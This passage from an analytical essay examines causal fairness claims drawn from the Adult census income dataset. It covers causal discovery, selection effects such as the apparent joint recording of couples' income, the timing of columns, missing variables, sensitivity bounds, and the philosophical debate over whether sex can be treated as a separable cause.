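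Ghai and Mueller then deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and hours. In the new data, 21% of women had high incomes instead of 12%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 percentage points to 6. A classifier trained on these data was 75% accurate on the original labels, down from 82%. About 75% of the people in the sample had low incomes, so predicting a low income for everybody would have been about as accurate.

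The same controls can increase the gap. When the researchers doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, only 1% of women had high incomes, compared with 38% of men. They present this as a way someone could misuse the tool. In a user study, D-BIAS did better than an automated method on trust, interpretability and accountability, but people can trust a graph they helped draw even if it is wrong.

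### How much background knowledge settles

A natural response to this disagreement is to run these algorithms only with background knowledge. Sex comes before marriage, work and income, so a researcher can rule out many arrows in advance. In the audit by Valério's group, a simple ordering reduced 470 graphs to 16. Such an ordering would also direct the line between gender and occupation that Monjezi and colleagues left undirected. Researchers can combine this knowledge with an algorithm that allows hidden causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for COMPAS by running FCI and then discarding graphs that conflict with what is known about the defendants.

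Some evidence also suggests that discovery can work well under good conditions. In an experiment on artificial data in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), a fairness method performed about as well with a graph learned by GES as with one derived from the true graph. But artificial data can satisfy an algorithm's assumptions by design, and Adult almost certainly violates some of them.

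In the audit of Adult, the background knowledge comes close to supplying the answer by itself. De Lara and colleagues' proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity applies here because the ordering prevents other columns from causing sex and BOSS assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Ordinary classifiers trained on Adult do not achieve parity, and proxies for sex can preserve much of the gap between predictions for men and women when the sex column is missing. Any classifier with such a gap is counterfactually unfair under every graph that the ordering allows. Apart from errors in fitting the equations, the verdict therefore depends only on the ordering and a comparison of predictions for men and women, not on which arrows BOSS finds.

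The verdict may still be right, since the ordering is much more believable than a graph in which marriage determines sex, but the algorithm contributed little to it. Discovery could add something by showing how sex affects income, for example whether through hours, occupation or marriage. The ordering doesn't help with this, because it puts all nine of the other columns in one group and does not constrain the arrows among them. Those arrows determine the path-specific estimates, and they remained highly uncertain after Valério's group imposed the ordering.

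Studies of medical data, where inferred graphs can be checked against a reference graph, also give reason for caution about individual paths. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), a study of heart failure, PC and FCI each recovered 7 of the reference graph's 27 connections, and GES recovered 6. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues used language models to infer a graph for Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, but 12 of 15 runs led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of sex. Their own method drew the most accurate graphs on average but led to the wrong conclusion in all five of its runs, mostly because it omitted the arrow from sex to brain volume.

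The causal order of Adult's later columns is also less certain than the position of sex. Long hours may result from marriage, or they may affect whether and when a person marries. Some people return to study after marrying. Adult records each person only once, so it cannot show which came first. A researcher who sets the direction of these arrows by hand can obtain a single graph and a precise estimate, but both depend on choices that the researcher cannot test with the 1994 records.

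## What selection, timing and missing variables do to causal claims

The path-specific estimates and the graphs from causal discovery rely on Adult's rows and columns as they are. Even a correct graph would not make the estimates reliable, because Becker's filters determine who is in the file, the columns refer to different dates, and several likely causes of income are missing.

### Keeping only people with work and income

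Becker kept only people who had worked and had an income. This filter distorts comparisons between men and women if it selects different kinds of men and women. In causal terms, having a job is a collider, because both sex and earning potential (skills, health and so on) can affect it.

Suppose that half of all men and half of all women have high earning potential, and that 90% of men work regardless of their potential. Suppose also that 90% of women with high potential work, but only 45% of women with low potential do, perhaps because their pay would not cover childcare. Out of 1,000 women, 450 with high potential and 225 with low potential then have jobs, so high potential is more common among working women (67%) than among working men (50%). The table adds invented rates of high income.

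| Invented example | High income, high potential | High income, low potential | High income among actual workers | High income if half the workers had high potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Women | 30% | 6% | 22% | 18% |
| Gap | 20 points | 4 points | 8 points | 12 points |

Data on workers only would show a gap of 8 points, a third less than the 12-point gap between men and women with the same mix of potential. But selection can also exaggerate a gap. If women with high potential often stayed at home instead, perhaps because they had married high earners, only a third of working women would have high potential. Then 14% of working women would have high incomes, and the data would show a gap of 16 points.

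Adult has no rows for people without jobs, so researchers cannot use it to determine the direction of selection. Comparing men and women with the same education helps only to the extent that education captures earning potential. These limits affect any claim about what women would earn if they had the same opportunities as men, but they don't affect descriptions of the people in the file.

Women are 33% of the people in Adult but 52% of the people surveyed. The second figure comes from OpenML's *Census-Income*, a copy of the KDD dataset, which applies none of Becker's filters and has 155,775 female and 143,510 male respondents from the 1994 and 1995 surveys. Differences in employment explain only part of the gap, because women made up about 46% of the American labour force at the time.

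### Why so few wives are in the file

Most of the missing women are wives. Adult lists 19,716 people as husbands and 2,331 as wives. The KDD dataset has about 31,000 spouses of householders per survey year, most of them presumably wives, and about six in ten American wives were in the labour force in the mid-1990s. At that rate, Adult should contain roughly 18,000 wives.

The filter on adjusted gross income (AGI) is a more likely cause of the shortage of wives in the dataset than unemployment or housework. Interviewers never asked for AGI. According to IPUMS CPS, the Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns from people's survey answers and outside data. American couples usually file a joint return, which has one AGI for both spouses. *UH_AGI_A1*, the IPUMS CPS entry for this variable from 1992 to 2010, states that the "value is from tax filing unit head". If the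 bureau entered a couple's total on the husband's record and left the wife's at zero, Becker's requirement of an AGI over $100 would have removed almost every working wife.

A later version of the tax model worked much this way. Lin (2022), in *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model*, explains that the model assumes every married couple files jointly, adds the spouses' incomes together, and merges the results back into the main filer's record. The bureau introduced that version in 2004, ten years after Adult's survey. O'Hara (2004), in *New Methods for Simulating CPS Taxes*, compares it with the old one, whose method had not changed since the early 1980s. O'Hara's list of key changes covers how the model forms filing units and estimates missing amounts, not whose record holds the result.

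The IPUMS wording could also mean that the bureau copied the head's AGI to everyone in the filing unit. The bureau did enter filing status for both spouses. The KDD dataset has 127,319 people living with a spouse and 119,325 joint filers, about twice as many joint filers as there would be if only one spouse per couple had that status. But if the bureau had copied AGI in the same way, working wives would have passed Becker's filter.

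The number of high earners is a separate check, because the KDD dataset uses each person's own income. The dataset has about 150,000 people per year, which must be nearly everyone surveyed, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996* documents a file with only 130,476.

| People above $50,000 | KDD dataset, personal income, average per year | Adult, one year |
|---|---|---|
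| Men | 7,300 | about 9,900 |
| Women | 1,980 | about 1,770 |

Adult has about 2,600 more high-earning men than the survey seems to contain, and filtering can't explain this because a filter can only remove people. Capital gains could explain part of the surplus, because they count towards AGI but not towards personal income in the survey. To explain all of it, most of the 4,035 people in Adult with any gains would have to be men whom those gains lifted over the threshold. Adding wives' incomes to their husbands' would easily produce the surplus.

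The number of workers also suggests that a filter on personal income could not explain Adult's size. The KDD dataset has about 74,000 people per year with an occupation, while Adult has 48,842 people in total. Removing people with an income of $100 or less would not exclude that many workers, because few people with jobs have incomes that low.

This evidence makes joint recording the most likely reason for the shortage of wives, but it is circumstantial. A direct test would be to check whether working wives have an AGI of zero in the March 1994 records.

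### What joint incomes would do to the estimates

If this explanation is right, the label for most married people in Adult is based on the couple's combined income. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* defines the label as whether the "respondent's income" exceeds $50,000, and Ding and colleagues also treat it as individual income. Under joint recording, an unmarried man who earns $35,000 would be below the threshold. A married man who earns the same amount would be above it if his wife earned $20,000, and she would not be in the file.

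O'Hara reports that, under the old tax model, the median adjusted gross income in 2002 was $58,085 for joint returns and $19,030 for single ones. The second income explains only part of this difference, because couples also differ from single people in age and other ways. Still, a fixed $50,000 threshold would separate couples from single people quite well even if marriage had no effect on anyone's pay.

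Joint recording would also explain why married women in Adult have high incomes slightly more often than married men (47% compared with 45%). The few wives in the file would be those the tax model treated as the main filer, and their labels would include their husbands' incomes.

The estimates of indirect discrimination would be affected most. Zhang, Wu and Wu attributed 17.5 percentage points of the gap between men and women to paths through marital status. Giving women the marital status of men would increase the share of women with incomes above $50,000, but partly by adding a husband's income to their own, and that part of the increase has nothing to do with discrimination. The same applies to Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio of 3.16, which includes those paths.

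However, the income gap between men and women would not disappear. In the KDD dataset, 10.2% of males and 2.5% of females have personal incomes above $50,000, so males are about four times as likely to exceed that amount. In Adult, men are 2.8 times as likely. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the KDD dataset includes children and people without jobs, but they give no reason to think that joint recording created the gap.

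### Which year each column describes

A cause must come before its effect, but Adult's columns do not follow that order. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, income and employment data in the March survey refer to the preceding year, while demographic data refer to the time of the interview. The "1994" incomes in Adult are therefore from 1993.

Hours of work probably also refer to 1993, because Becker's filter uses the variable HRSWK, which the 1996 documentation lists among the March supplement items. Workclass probably describes the job a person held when interviewed, because Adult includes the category "never worked", which the bureau uses for current jobs but not for the longest job of the previous year.

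| Columns | Probable date |
|---|---|
| Income, hours, capital gains and losses | 1993 |
| Age, education, marital status, relationship | March 1994 |
| Workclass, occupation | March 1994 |

Most people had the same job and the same spouse at both times, so the mismatch does not affect them. But a manager who earned $60,000 in 1993, lost the job and became a clerk in February 1994 would appear in Adult as a clerk with a high income. A woman who married in January 1994 would appear as married, although she earned her 1993 income while single. In these cases, a causal arrow from occupation or marital status to income runs backwards in time.

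According to IPUMS CPS, the tax model simulated the figures for capital gains and losses. In the old model, according to O'Hara, the bureau gave randomly chosen filing units an average gain for their AGI class, which is why OpenML counts only 133 different capital gains among the 299,285 people in the KDD dataset. The model then added the simulated gain to reported income to obtain AGI, so the gain both depended on income and counted toward it. A classifier that uses the capital-gain column is therefore partly learning the bureau's rule for assigning gains.

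When a respondent did not answer the income questions, the bureau copied the answers of someone with similar demographic and economic characteristics. This is a sensible way to estimate national totals, but it weakens the association between income and any characteristic that the bureau did not use for matching. Adult includes the copied incomes but leaves out the flags that mark them in the survey files.

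### When marriage, hours and income affect each other

Better timing data alone would not establish the direction of causation, because two variables can affect each other. Marriage may lead a man to work longer hours and earn more, but a high income may also make him more likely to marry. Someone with a well-paid job may work longer hours because each hour pays more, and the longer hours raise their income further.

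If income affects who marries, the data can look as though marriage affects income. Suppose that marriage has no effect on pay, and that 300 of 1,000 single men have high incomes. Over the next few years, 60% of the high earners marry but only 40% of the others do. There are then 460 married men, 180 of them high earners (39%), and 540 unmarried men, 120 of them high earners (22%). An analyst who draws a causal graph with an arrow from marriage to income would wrongly report the 17-point gap as an effect of marriage.

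A causal graph cannot contain both marriage → income and income → marriage, because the two arrows form a cycle. The usual solution is to give each variable a date:

marriage in 1992 → income in 1993 → marriage in 1994

This graph has no cycle, but estimating it requires each person's marital status at two dates, and Adult has only one. The survey could supply a second date for some people, because it interviews each household for four consecutive months and again in the same months a year later. About half the households in one March survey are therefore due for interview the next March. For those who stay at the same address, a researcher could compare a person's marital status in March 1994 with their income during that year. Adult has no identifiers for linking a person's records across the two surveys.

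Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, used Adult to build a simulator that generates data over time, for testing methods of estimating causal effects. The simulation starts with 50,000 artificial people, whose average income Johansson adjusted to match the US population of 2023. The simulator's rules determine the true effects, so researchers can compare their estimates with the correct values. But Adult contains only one observation per person, so the rules for how people change from one period to the next have to be assumed. A method that succeeds on the simulator works under those assumptions, which may not describe real careers.

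### Causes that Adult does not record

Several likely causes of income are missing from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's list of columns. The survey recorded some of them.

| Missing cause | Why it could matter | What the survey records |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | People who left paid work to raise children have fewer years of it | Weeks and hours worked in the previous year |
| Employer | Some employers pay more than others for the same job | Industry and size of employer |
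| Children | Parenthood may affect mothers' and fathers' careers differently | Children living in the household |
| Local labour market | High pay is more common in some places | State, and for many people the metropolitan area or county |

Many of these variables are therefore missing because Becker left out their columns, and a researcher could recover them from the original records. The main exception is years of experience, which can't be recovered this way. Age is a poor substitute, particularly for women. Two 45-year-old accountants, one with 22 years of work and the other with 12, can have identical rows in Adult except for their incomes.

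These omissions affect causal estimates in different ways. Men and women live in the same places, so leaving out the local labour market should hardly change the estimated effect of sex. But it could exaggerate the effect of education if graduates tend to move to cities where everyone earns more. Experience, employer and children are probably mediators between sex and income. Leaving them out does not change the total effect of sex, but the estimated direct effect then combines unequal pay for equal work with the consequences of career breaks and of working for different employers.

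Adult also contains no records of employers' decisions. It does not show who applied for a job, received an offer or asked for a raise, or what a colleague in the same post earned. To detect discrimination by employers, researchers need such records, or an experiment in which they send out applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. If the label adds two spouses' incomes together, it also does not measure what an employer paid one person.

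### Comparison with a study of wages

Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn's 2017 review, *The Gender Wage Gap*, illustrates what researchers measure when they design a study to explain pay differences. They compared the hourly pay of full-time employees aged 25 to 64, using data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. That study has followed the same American families for decades, so its data include how many years people have actually worked. The table shows Blau and Kahn's results for 2010.

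| Characteristics held equal | Women's hourly pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Education, experience, region and race | 82% |
| The same, plus occupation, industry and union coverage | 92% |

Differences in occupation and industry accounted for about half of the original gap, and differences in experience for about a seventh. Blau and Kahn could not explain 38% of the gap with the characteristics they measured.

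Adult's 19-point gap is the difference between the shares of men and women with incomes above $50,000, so it does not measure how much less women earn. The income is yearly, so it rises with hours worked, and it includes money from investments and pensions as well as pay. A researcher can adjust for weekly hours but not for weeks worked during the year.

Even with better data, the unexplained 38% does not measure discrimination. Some of it may reflect differences the survey did not record, and comparing people in the same occupation leaves out any discrimination that kept women out of better-paid jobs.

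### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to change their conclusion, instead of assuming that no important cause is missing. In 2019, Niki Kilbertus and co-authors developed a version for counterfactual fairness. It assumes a given amount of hidden confounding between columns and calculates how far a supposedly fair model's predictions could differ from those of a model that accounts for the confounding. In 2024, Maresa Schröder and colleagues published a method that gives upper and lower bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects, given a limit on the strength of the hidden cause.

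Jake Fawkes and co-authors applied the idea to ordinary measures such as demographic parity in *The Fragility of Fairness*, also from 2024. They allowed for biased selection and for labels that only approximate the outcome of interest, both problems in Adult. Across 14 widely used fairness datasets, they found that even small biases could undermine a fairness assessment. Zanna and colleagues cite this study and Schröder's in arguing that a fairness conclusion may depend on assumptions about mechanisms that cannot be learned from the data.

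A simple version of the calculation can be applied to the 2017 estimates for Adult. If a hidden variable has the same effect on everyone, leaving it out changes an estimated difference between two groups by about

(effect of the variable on the share above $50,000) × (difference in how common it is in the two groups)

Zhang, Wu and Wu estimated a direct effect of 2.5 percentage points, below their limit of 5, so they reported no direct discrimination. If an uninterrupted career raised the chance of a high income by 10 points and were 25 points more common among men, it would account for the entire effect. An error in the other direction could reverse their conclusion. In the selection example above, high potential was 17 points more common among working women than among working men. If high potential raised the chance of a high income by 15 points, selection would have lowered the estimate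 by 2.5 points, and the corrected effect would reach the limit. Neither hidden variable is unusually strong, so the data do not support a firm conclusion about direct discrimination.

The effect through marital status is harder to overturn in this way. About 62% of the men in Adult and 15% of the women are married, a difference of 47 points. For that difference to produce an effect of 17.5 points, marriage must raise a woman's chance of a high income by about 37 points. To bring the effect below the 5-point limit, a hidden cause would have to account for about 27 of those 37 points. For example, it could raise the chance of a high income by 40 points and be 67 points more common among married people than unmarried people. Good health and ambition are unlikely to differ that much between the two groups.

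But this apparent robustness applies only to unmeasured causes. If the label for married people includes a spouse's income, much of the 37 points could come from adding two incomes together, and a bound on the strength of an unmeasured cause would not reveal this.

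## Whether sex can be treated as a separable cause

Better records could correct Adult's filters, dates and missing columns, but splitting the income gap into direct and indirect effects of sex might still be a mistake. It would be one if a person's sex cannot be changed, even in imagination, while everything else about them stays the same.

### What modularity requires

Suppose that sex (S) affects marital status (M) and that both affect income (Y). A causal graph with these arrows stands for two equations:

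M = f(S, U)

Y = g(S, M, V)

where U and V are all the other influences. To calculate the direct effect of sex among married people, a researcher imagines that everyone is married and compares the two sexes:

P(Y = 1 | do(M = married, S = male)) − P(Y = 1 | do(M = married, S = female))

Making everyone married overrides the first equation. The comparison makes sense only if the second equation stays as it was. It therefore assumes modularity, which means that each equation describes a separate mechanism that could change while the others stay the same.

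Adult contains a simple case where modularity fails. The education and education-num columns record the same fact, so nobody can change a person's education from a bachelor's to a master's degree and leave education-num at 13. The two columns are perfectly associated, but a causal graph should not have an arrow between them because neither causes the other. The dispute is over whether sex is related to marriage and work in a similar way.

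### The argument against separating sex from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex are really part of it. Lily Hu is a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann is a professor of law and sociology. Their argument has five steps:

1. An arrow from sex to marriage or work treats sex as a trait that a person has independently of those things.
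2. By modularity, sex would then keep its meaning and its other effects in a world where men and women had the same marriages, jobs and ambitions.
3. But being a man or a woman, as a social status, consists largely of such patterns and the expectations that go with them.
4. Changing the patterns therefore changes the status itself, and the rest of the graph cannot be relied on to stay the same.
5. An effect of sex "on its own", without these patterns, is not what concerns people about sex discrimination.

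Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the third step with a comparison to religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what Catholicism is, a relation they call constitutive. Someone could draw a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to this practice and belief, but Catholicism does not cause them in the way that a thrown rock breaks a window. A cause comes before its effect, while constituents exist at the same time as the thing they make up, like the atoms in a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom produces a different substance, not water with one property changed.

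Individual Catholics can skip Mass, and an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this but argue that skipping Mass changes only a fact about that person, and that Mass remains part of what the employer understands by "Catholic".

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, treats the choice of department as a mediator and the direct arrow from sex to admission as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that "math is a male-y thing". They argue that sex, as our society understands it, partly consists of patterns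 like more men applying to study mathematics and people associating the subject with men. On their view, we cannot determine whether the university actually discriminates by asking how it would treat women in a world without this pattern.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the third step mainly with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, acts irrationally and unkindly. But discrimination law does not exist to prevent this kind of wrong, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers expected less of them, earlobe type would become a category worth protecting. They conclude that a protected category must consist of more than a bodily trait.

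The example shows that social patterns explain why sex discrimination is a serious wrong, but it does not prove that they are part of sex. A virus matters because of the illness it causes, yet the illness is not part of the virus. Someone could likewise hold that sex is a bodily trait with many social consequences, and that these consequences make discrimination worse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reasonably answer that people who discriminate usually act on the social meaning of sex. For example, an employer may reject a woman because he expects her to leave when she has children, not because of her chromosomes.

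### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw a different kind of diagram, called a constitutive diagram, whose lines connect a social status to the practices, beliefs and relationships that make it up. The lines do not represent a sequence in time. A diagram of "university", for example, would include academic departments, students and an educational mission. A diagram of sex in the United States in 1994 might include bodily features, the expectations that husbands earn most of a couple's income and that wives look after children, and the association of certain jobs with men or women.

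With a causal graph, a researcher might ask how many more women would have high incomes if they married at the same rate as men. With a constitutive diagram, the researcher would instead ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if, say, nobody expected wives to do most of the childcare. The diagram identifies an expectation that people can then debate, but it does not determine whether an employer is wrong to act on it.

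Turning a causal diagram into a constitutive one would be difficult in practice, although *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), which introduces these ideas to machine learning researchers, describes it as a simple matter of reformatting. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not supply a finished diagram of sex, and they leave open how to decide what belongs in one. Data like Adult's cannot be used to decide this either, because a part of sex and an effect of sex can be equally strongly associated with it. A constitutive diagram also does not show how much of the income gap any constituent accounts for.

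### Which of Adult's columns the objection affects

The objection is much stronger for some columns than for others. For each column, the table describes what it would mean to change a person's sex while holding that column fixed.

| Column held fixed | What the change would involve | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| relationship | A female "Husband" or a male "Wife" | Very strong for these two labels |
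| marital-status | A same-sex marriage, or a change in the spouse's sex as well | Strong for married people |
| occupation | The same job, which people may associate with one sex | Moderate, and different for each job |
| hours-per-week | The same hours, but different expectations about work and family | Moderate |
| education | The same level of schooling | Weak |
| native-country, capital-gain, capital-loss | The same birthplace or the same profits and losses | Weak |

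The Adult dataset's relationship variable includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so an analysis cannot change a married person's sex while holding these values fixed, because a female "Husband" is a contradiction in terms. This problem does not depend on any theory of social status. Replacing both values with "Spouse" would remove the contradiction, but people would still expect different things of a married man and a married woman.

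Marital status has a similar problem. A married woman in the 1994 survey had a husband, and a man could not legally have married him. Changing her sex while keeping her married would mean changing her spouse's sex too, and a wife would probably have earned less than the husband did.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a legal version of this puzzle, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He has suffered sex discrimination if he is compared with a woman married to a man, but not if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. Weinberger defends causal tests of discrimination but agrees that no neutral fact about the man determines which comparison is right.

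Occupation is less clear. Adult includes women in management and men in clerical jobs, so comparing a man and a woman in the same job is coherent, but the result is hard to interpret. If employers pay less for private household service partly because they regard it as women's work, holding occupation fixed removes some of what sex means in the labour market. This concern hardly applies to level of schooling. It might apply to field of study, as in the mathematics example, but Adult does not record that.

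How strongly a proxy predicts sex is a poor guide to whether it is a constituent of sex. In Adult, marital status strongly predicts sex partly because Becker's filters removed most of the wives. This part of the association comes from how he selected the records and has nothing to do with what being a woman means.

If marital roles are part of sex as a social status, Zhang, Wu and Wu's split between direct and indirect discrimination divides that one status into two parts and calls only one of them direct. Nabi and Shpitser avoid this division by combining the two parts. But they also assume that features of the status can be separated, because they give the same imaginary person a man's marital status and a woman's education and job.

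### Sex assigned at conception

The simplest reply is that sex is set at conception, before marriage or work. Nabi and Shpitser describe gender as "randomized at conception", so that confounding is no longer a concern. Which sex chromosome a sperm carries is close to random and does not depend on the parents' income, education or neighbourhood. Comparing people conceived as boys with people conceived as girls therefore resembles a randomised trial. Marriage and work do not need to be held fixed, because any effect of sex that passes through them is part of the result.

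This reply can also answer the worry that changing sex would change what sex means. The total effect can be read as the average result of changing one person's sex at a time, and changing a single embryo would not alter the country's expectations of men and women. The worry arises when the definition is read as comparing an all-male world with an all-female one, since marriage as Americans knew it in 1994 would be impossible in either.

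A thought experiment in *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) supports the idea that such a comparison is coherent. In it, scientists randomly assign race to embryos 30 days after conception by altering their genes and swapping them between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it contains no contradiction. A version for sex would be simpler because the same parents can have either a boy or a girl, so the embryos would not need to be swapped.

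Weinberger objects that this is the wrong experiment for a typical discrimination case. A woman turned down for a job might never have applied if she had lived her whole life as a man, so imagining that life does not show whether she was rejected because of her sex. This objection has less force for Adult, which records no job applications. Income in middle age reflects decades of schooling, work and family life, so a lifelong comparison is sensible.

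However, the reply supports only a total effect, and Adult is badly suited to estimating even that. Sex is assigned at random among embryos, but Becker kept only people who later had work and income. This is like randomly assigning a drug and then examining only the patients who returned to work. The men and women in the file are no longer the groups that random assignment created.

The lottery also does not justify splitting the total effect into paths, because it assigns people a sex but not a spouse or an occupation. Nabi and Shpitser explain such splits with the example of smoking, which delivers both nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so researchers can imagine separating their effects. To split the effect of sex in the same way, they would need to identify a part of sex that affects pay but not marriage.

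### Changing the signal instead of the person

Audit experiments send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. They come close to isolating a separable part of sex because they change only what the employer believes about it. This matches a legal definition of discrimination that Nabi and Shpitser quote from a 1996 US appeals court ruling, under which the question is what the employer would have done if the employee's sex had been different "and everything else had been the same".

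Weinberger defends these experiments, using race as the main example. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan put typically Black or white names on fictional résumés. They chose the names using birth records and a survey, and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people did not reliably associate with Black applicants. Weinberger calls changing the name "signal manipulation". The new name is one the applicant would plausibly have had if their race had been different, and it matters only because employers treat it as a sign of race.

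On this view, race can be a social construct without being identical to its signals. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Originals are highly valued by social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect on price. But a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Abandoning causal claims would also create a problem for the law, which has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of their race from one who simply dislikes that person. Weinberger argues that this is impossible if changing someone's race means changing everything about them.

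Weinberger concedes that the method has limits, because the causal question is unclear when the list of signals is open-ended. In 2017, for example, actors re-enacted a presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with the sexes reversed, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many viewers disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have him smile less, but then other gestures would need changing too.

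In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that the difficulty arises even when experimenters change a single signal, because perceiving someone's race affects how people interpret everything else about that person. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to describe a push as violent when they thought the pusher was Black. Two situations that differ in perceived race therefore also differ in other ways, even if every other fact is the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still think discrimination can be tested, but they want researchers to state what they think perceiving race involves and which differences in treatment they consider unjust.

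Audit experiments remain one of the best ways to detect discrimination by employers, but their strengths do not justify causal estimates from Adult, which records people's reported sex and income, not how any employer responded to a signal of sex. Researchers can sometimes study the effect of a signal without running an experiment. One study compared the race of drivers whom police stopped during the day with that of drivers stopped at night, when officers could not easily see who was driving. Adult does not allow a similar comparison because no column distinguishes employers who knew a worker's sex from those who did not.

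Researchers can use Adult to audit a classifier. The classifier receives only the record, so changing "Female" to "Male" and running the classifier again is a well-defined intervention. But if the relationship column still contains "Wife", the result resembles a faulty test that Kohler-Hausmann describes, in which a man and a woman attend a job interview in the same dress. A classifier that doesn't use the sex column passes the audit automatically, even if it relies heavily on "Wife". The audit can't explain why women had lower incomes in 1994, because it examines only the classifier.

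### Philosophical defences of sex and race as causes

An older objection to treating sex or race as a cause is that nobody can manipulate them. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed it up as "no causation without manipulation". In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Judea Pearl calls this a dogma that led some researchers to avoid describing sex or race as causes. Marcellesi also rejects it, pointing out that a child's results in primary school clearly affect which secondary school the child attends, although Holland could not see how to assign such results in an experiment. Marcellesi argues that causation requires only that things could have been otherwise, not that anyone could manipulate them.

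Marcellesi also argues directly that race can be a cause, using an imagined society with one employer and two racial groups, A and B, whose members have the same degrees, experience, skills and preferences. The employer pays the As 30% less because he thinks their work is worth less. The natural explanation is that the As earn less because of their race, which makes race a cause. It is harder to argue that the real cause is the employer's perception of race when there are many employers, because it is unclear whose perception counts. The people in Adult worked for thousands of employers, so the problem is extreme there.

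These arguments rebut the older objection but not the one about modularity. Marcellesi assumes that the two groups in the example are identical in everything except race, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether a social category can be separated from the rest of life in this way. Men and women in Adult differ in both work and marriage.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues answer more directly in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept for the sake of argument that gender consists of social features, such as names, clothing and education, but they describe gender and these features at two levels, each with its own causal graph. Similarly, if a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, both the object's being red and its being crimson caused the peck. Red and crimson don't belong in the same causal graph, however, because an object cannot change from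 red to blue and remain crimson. In the case of gender, a set of rules called an alignment specifies which combinations of features count as which gender.

This works perfectly only if every change in the constituents that counts as the same change of gender has the same effect. Suppose two different sets of changes to family role and occupation would each turn a woman into a man under the alignment. If one raised the chance of a high income by 5 percentage points and the other by 20, "the effect of gender" would have no single value. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate agreement, but differences this large seem likely for something as broad as yearly income.

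Under their solution, a graph that contains gender must leave out its constituents. If marital role is one of them, a researcher can still say that gender affects income, but cannot put marital status between the two and calculate an effect that passes through it. This would rule out path-specific estimates like those researchers have drawn from Adult.

Even some supporters of causal analysis now recommend narrower claims. James Woodward, a leading philosopher of causation whose definition of modularity Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote, argues in *Race as a Cause* (2026) that the claim that race causes income involves failures of modularity and unclear interventions. He still considers causal analysis central to reducing racial inequality, but wants researchers to study the specific mechanisms that produce disadvantage. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) is more favourable to broad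 estimates, treating them as a possible starting point for finding those mechanisms.

If the same reasoning applies to sex, researchers would replace "How much does sex affect income?" with questions such as whether employers pay women less for the same work, or whether the cost of childcare keeps mothers in part-time jobs. These questions are about changes to pay decisions or childcare costs, which are much easier to define than a change of sex, but Adult has no data on either.

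### Why more columns would not answer the objection

Missing data and modularity are separate problems. An ideal version of Adult would include people without jobs, record each spouse's own income, and follow everyone from birth with complete information about work, children and employers. Researchers could then deal with selection, timing and most confounding, but they would still have to decide whether a career break to raise children is an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman meant in that society.

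Additional columns can make this decision harder. Number of children, part-time work and industry would all help explain incomes, but each may also be part of sex as a social status. As a researcher holds more of them fixed, the remaining "direct effect" compares men and women whose lives are less and less typical of either sex. A small direct effect could mean that employers treat similar people alike, or that the researcher has removed most of what makes sex matter. Choosing between these interpretations requires an account of what sex is and which treatment is unfair, and a larger survey would not provide one.
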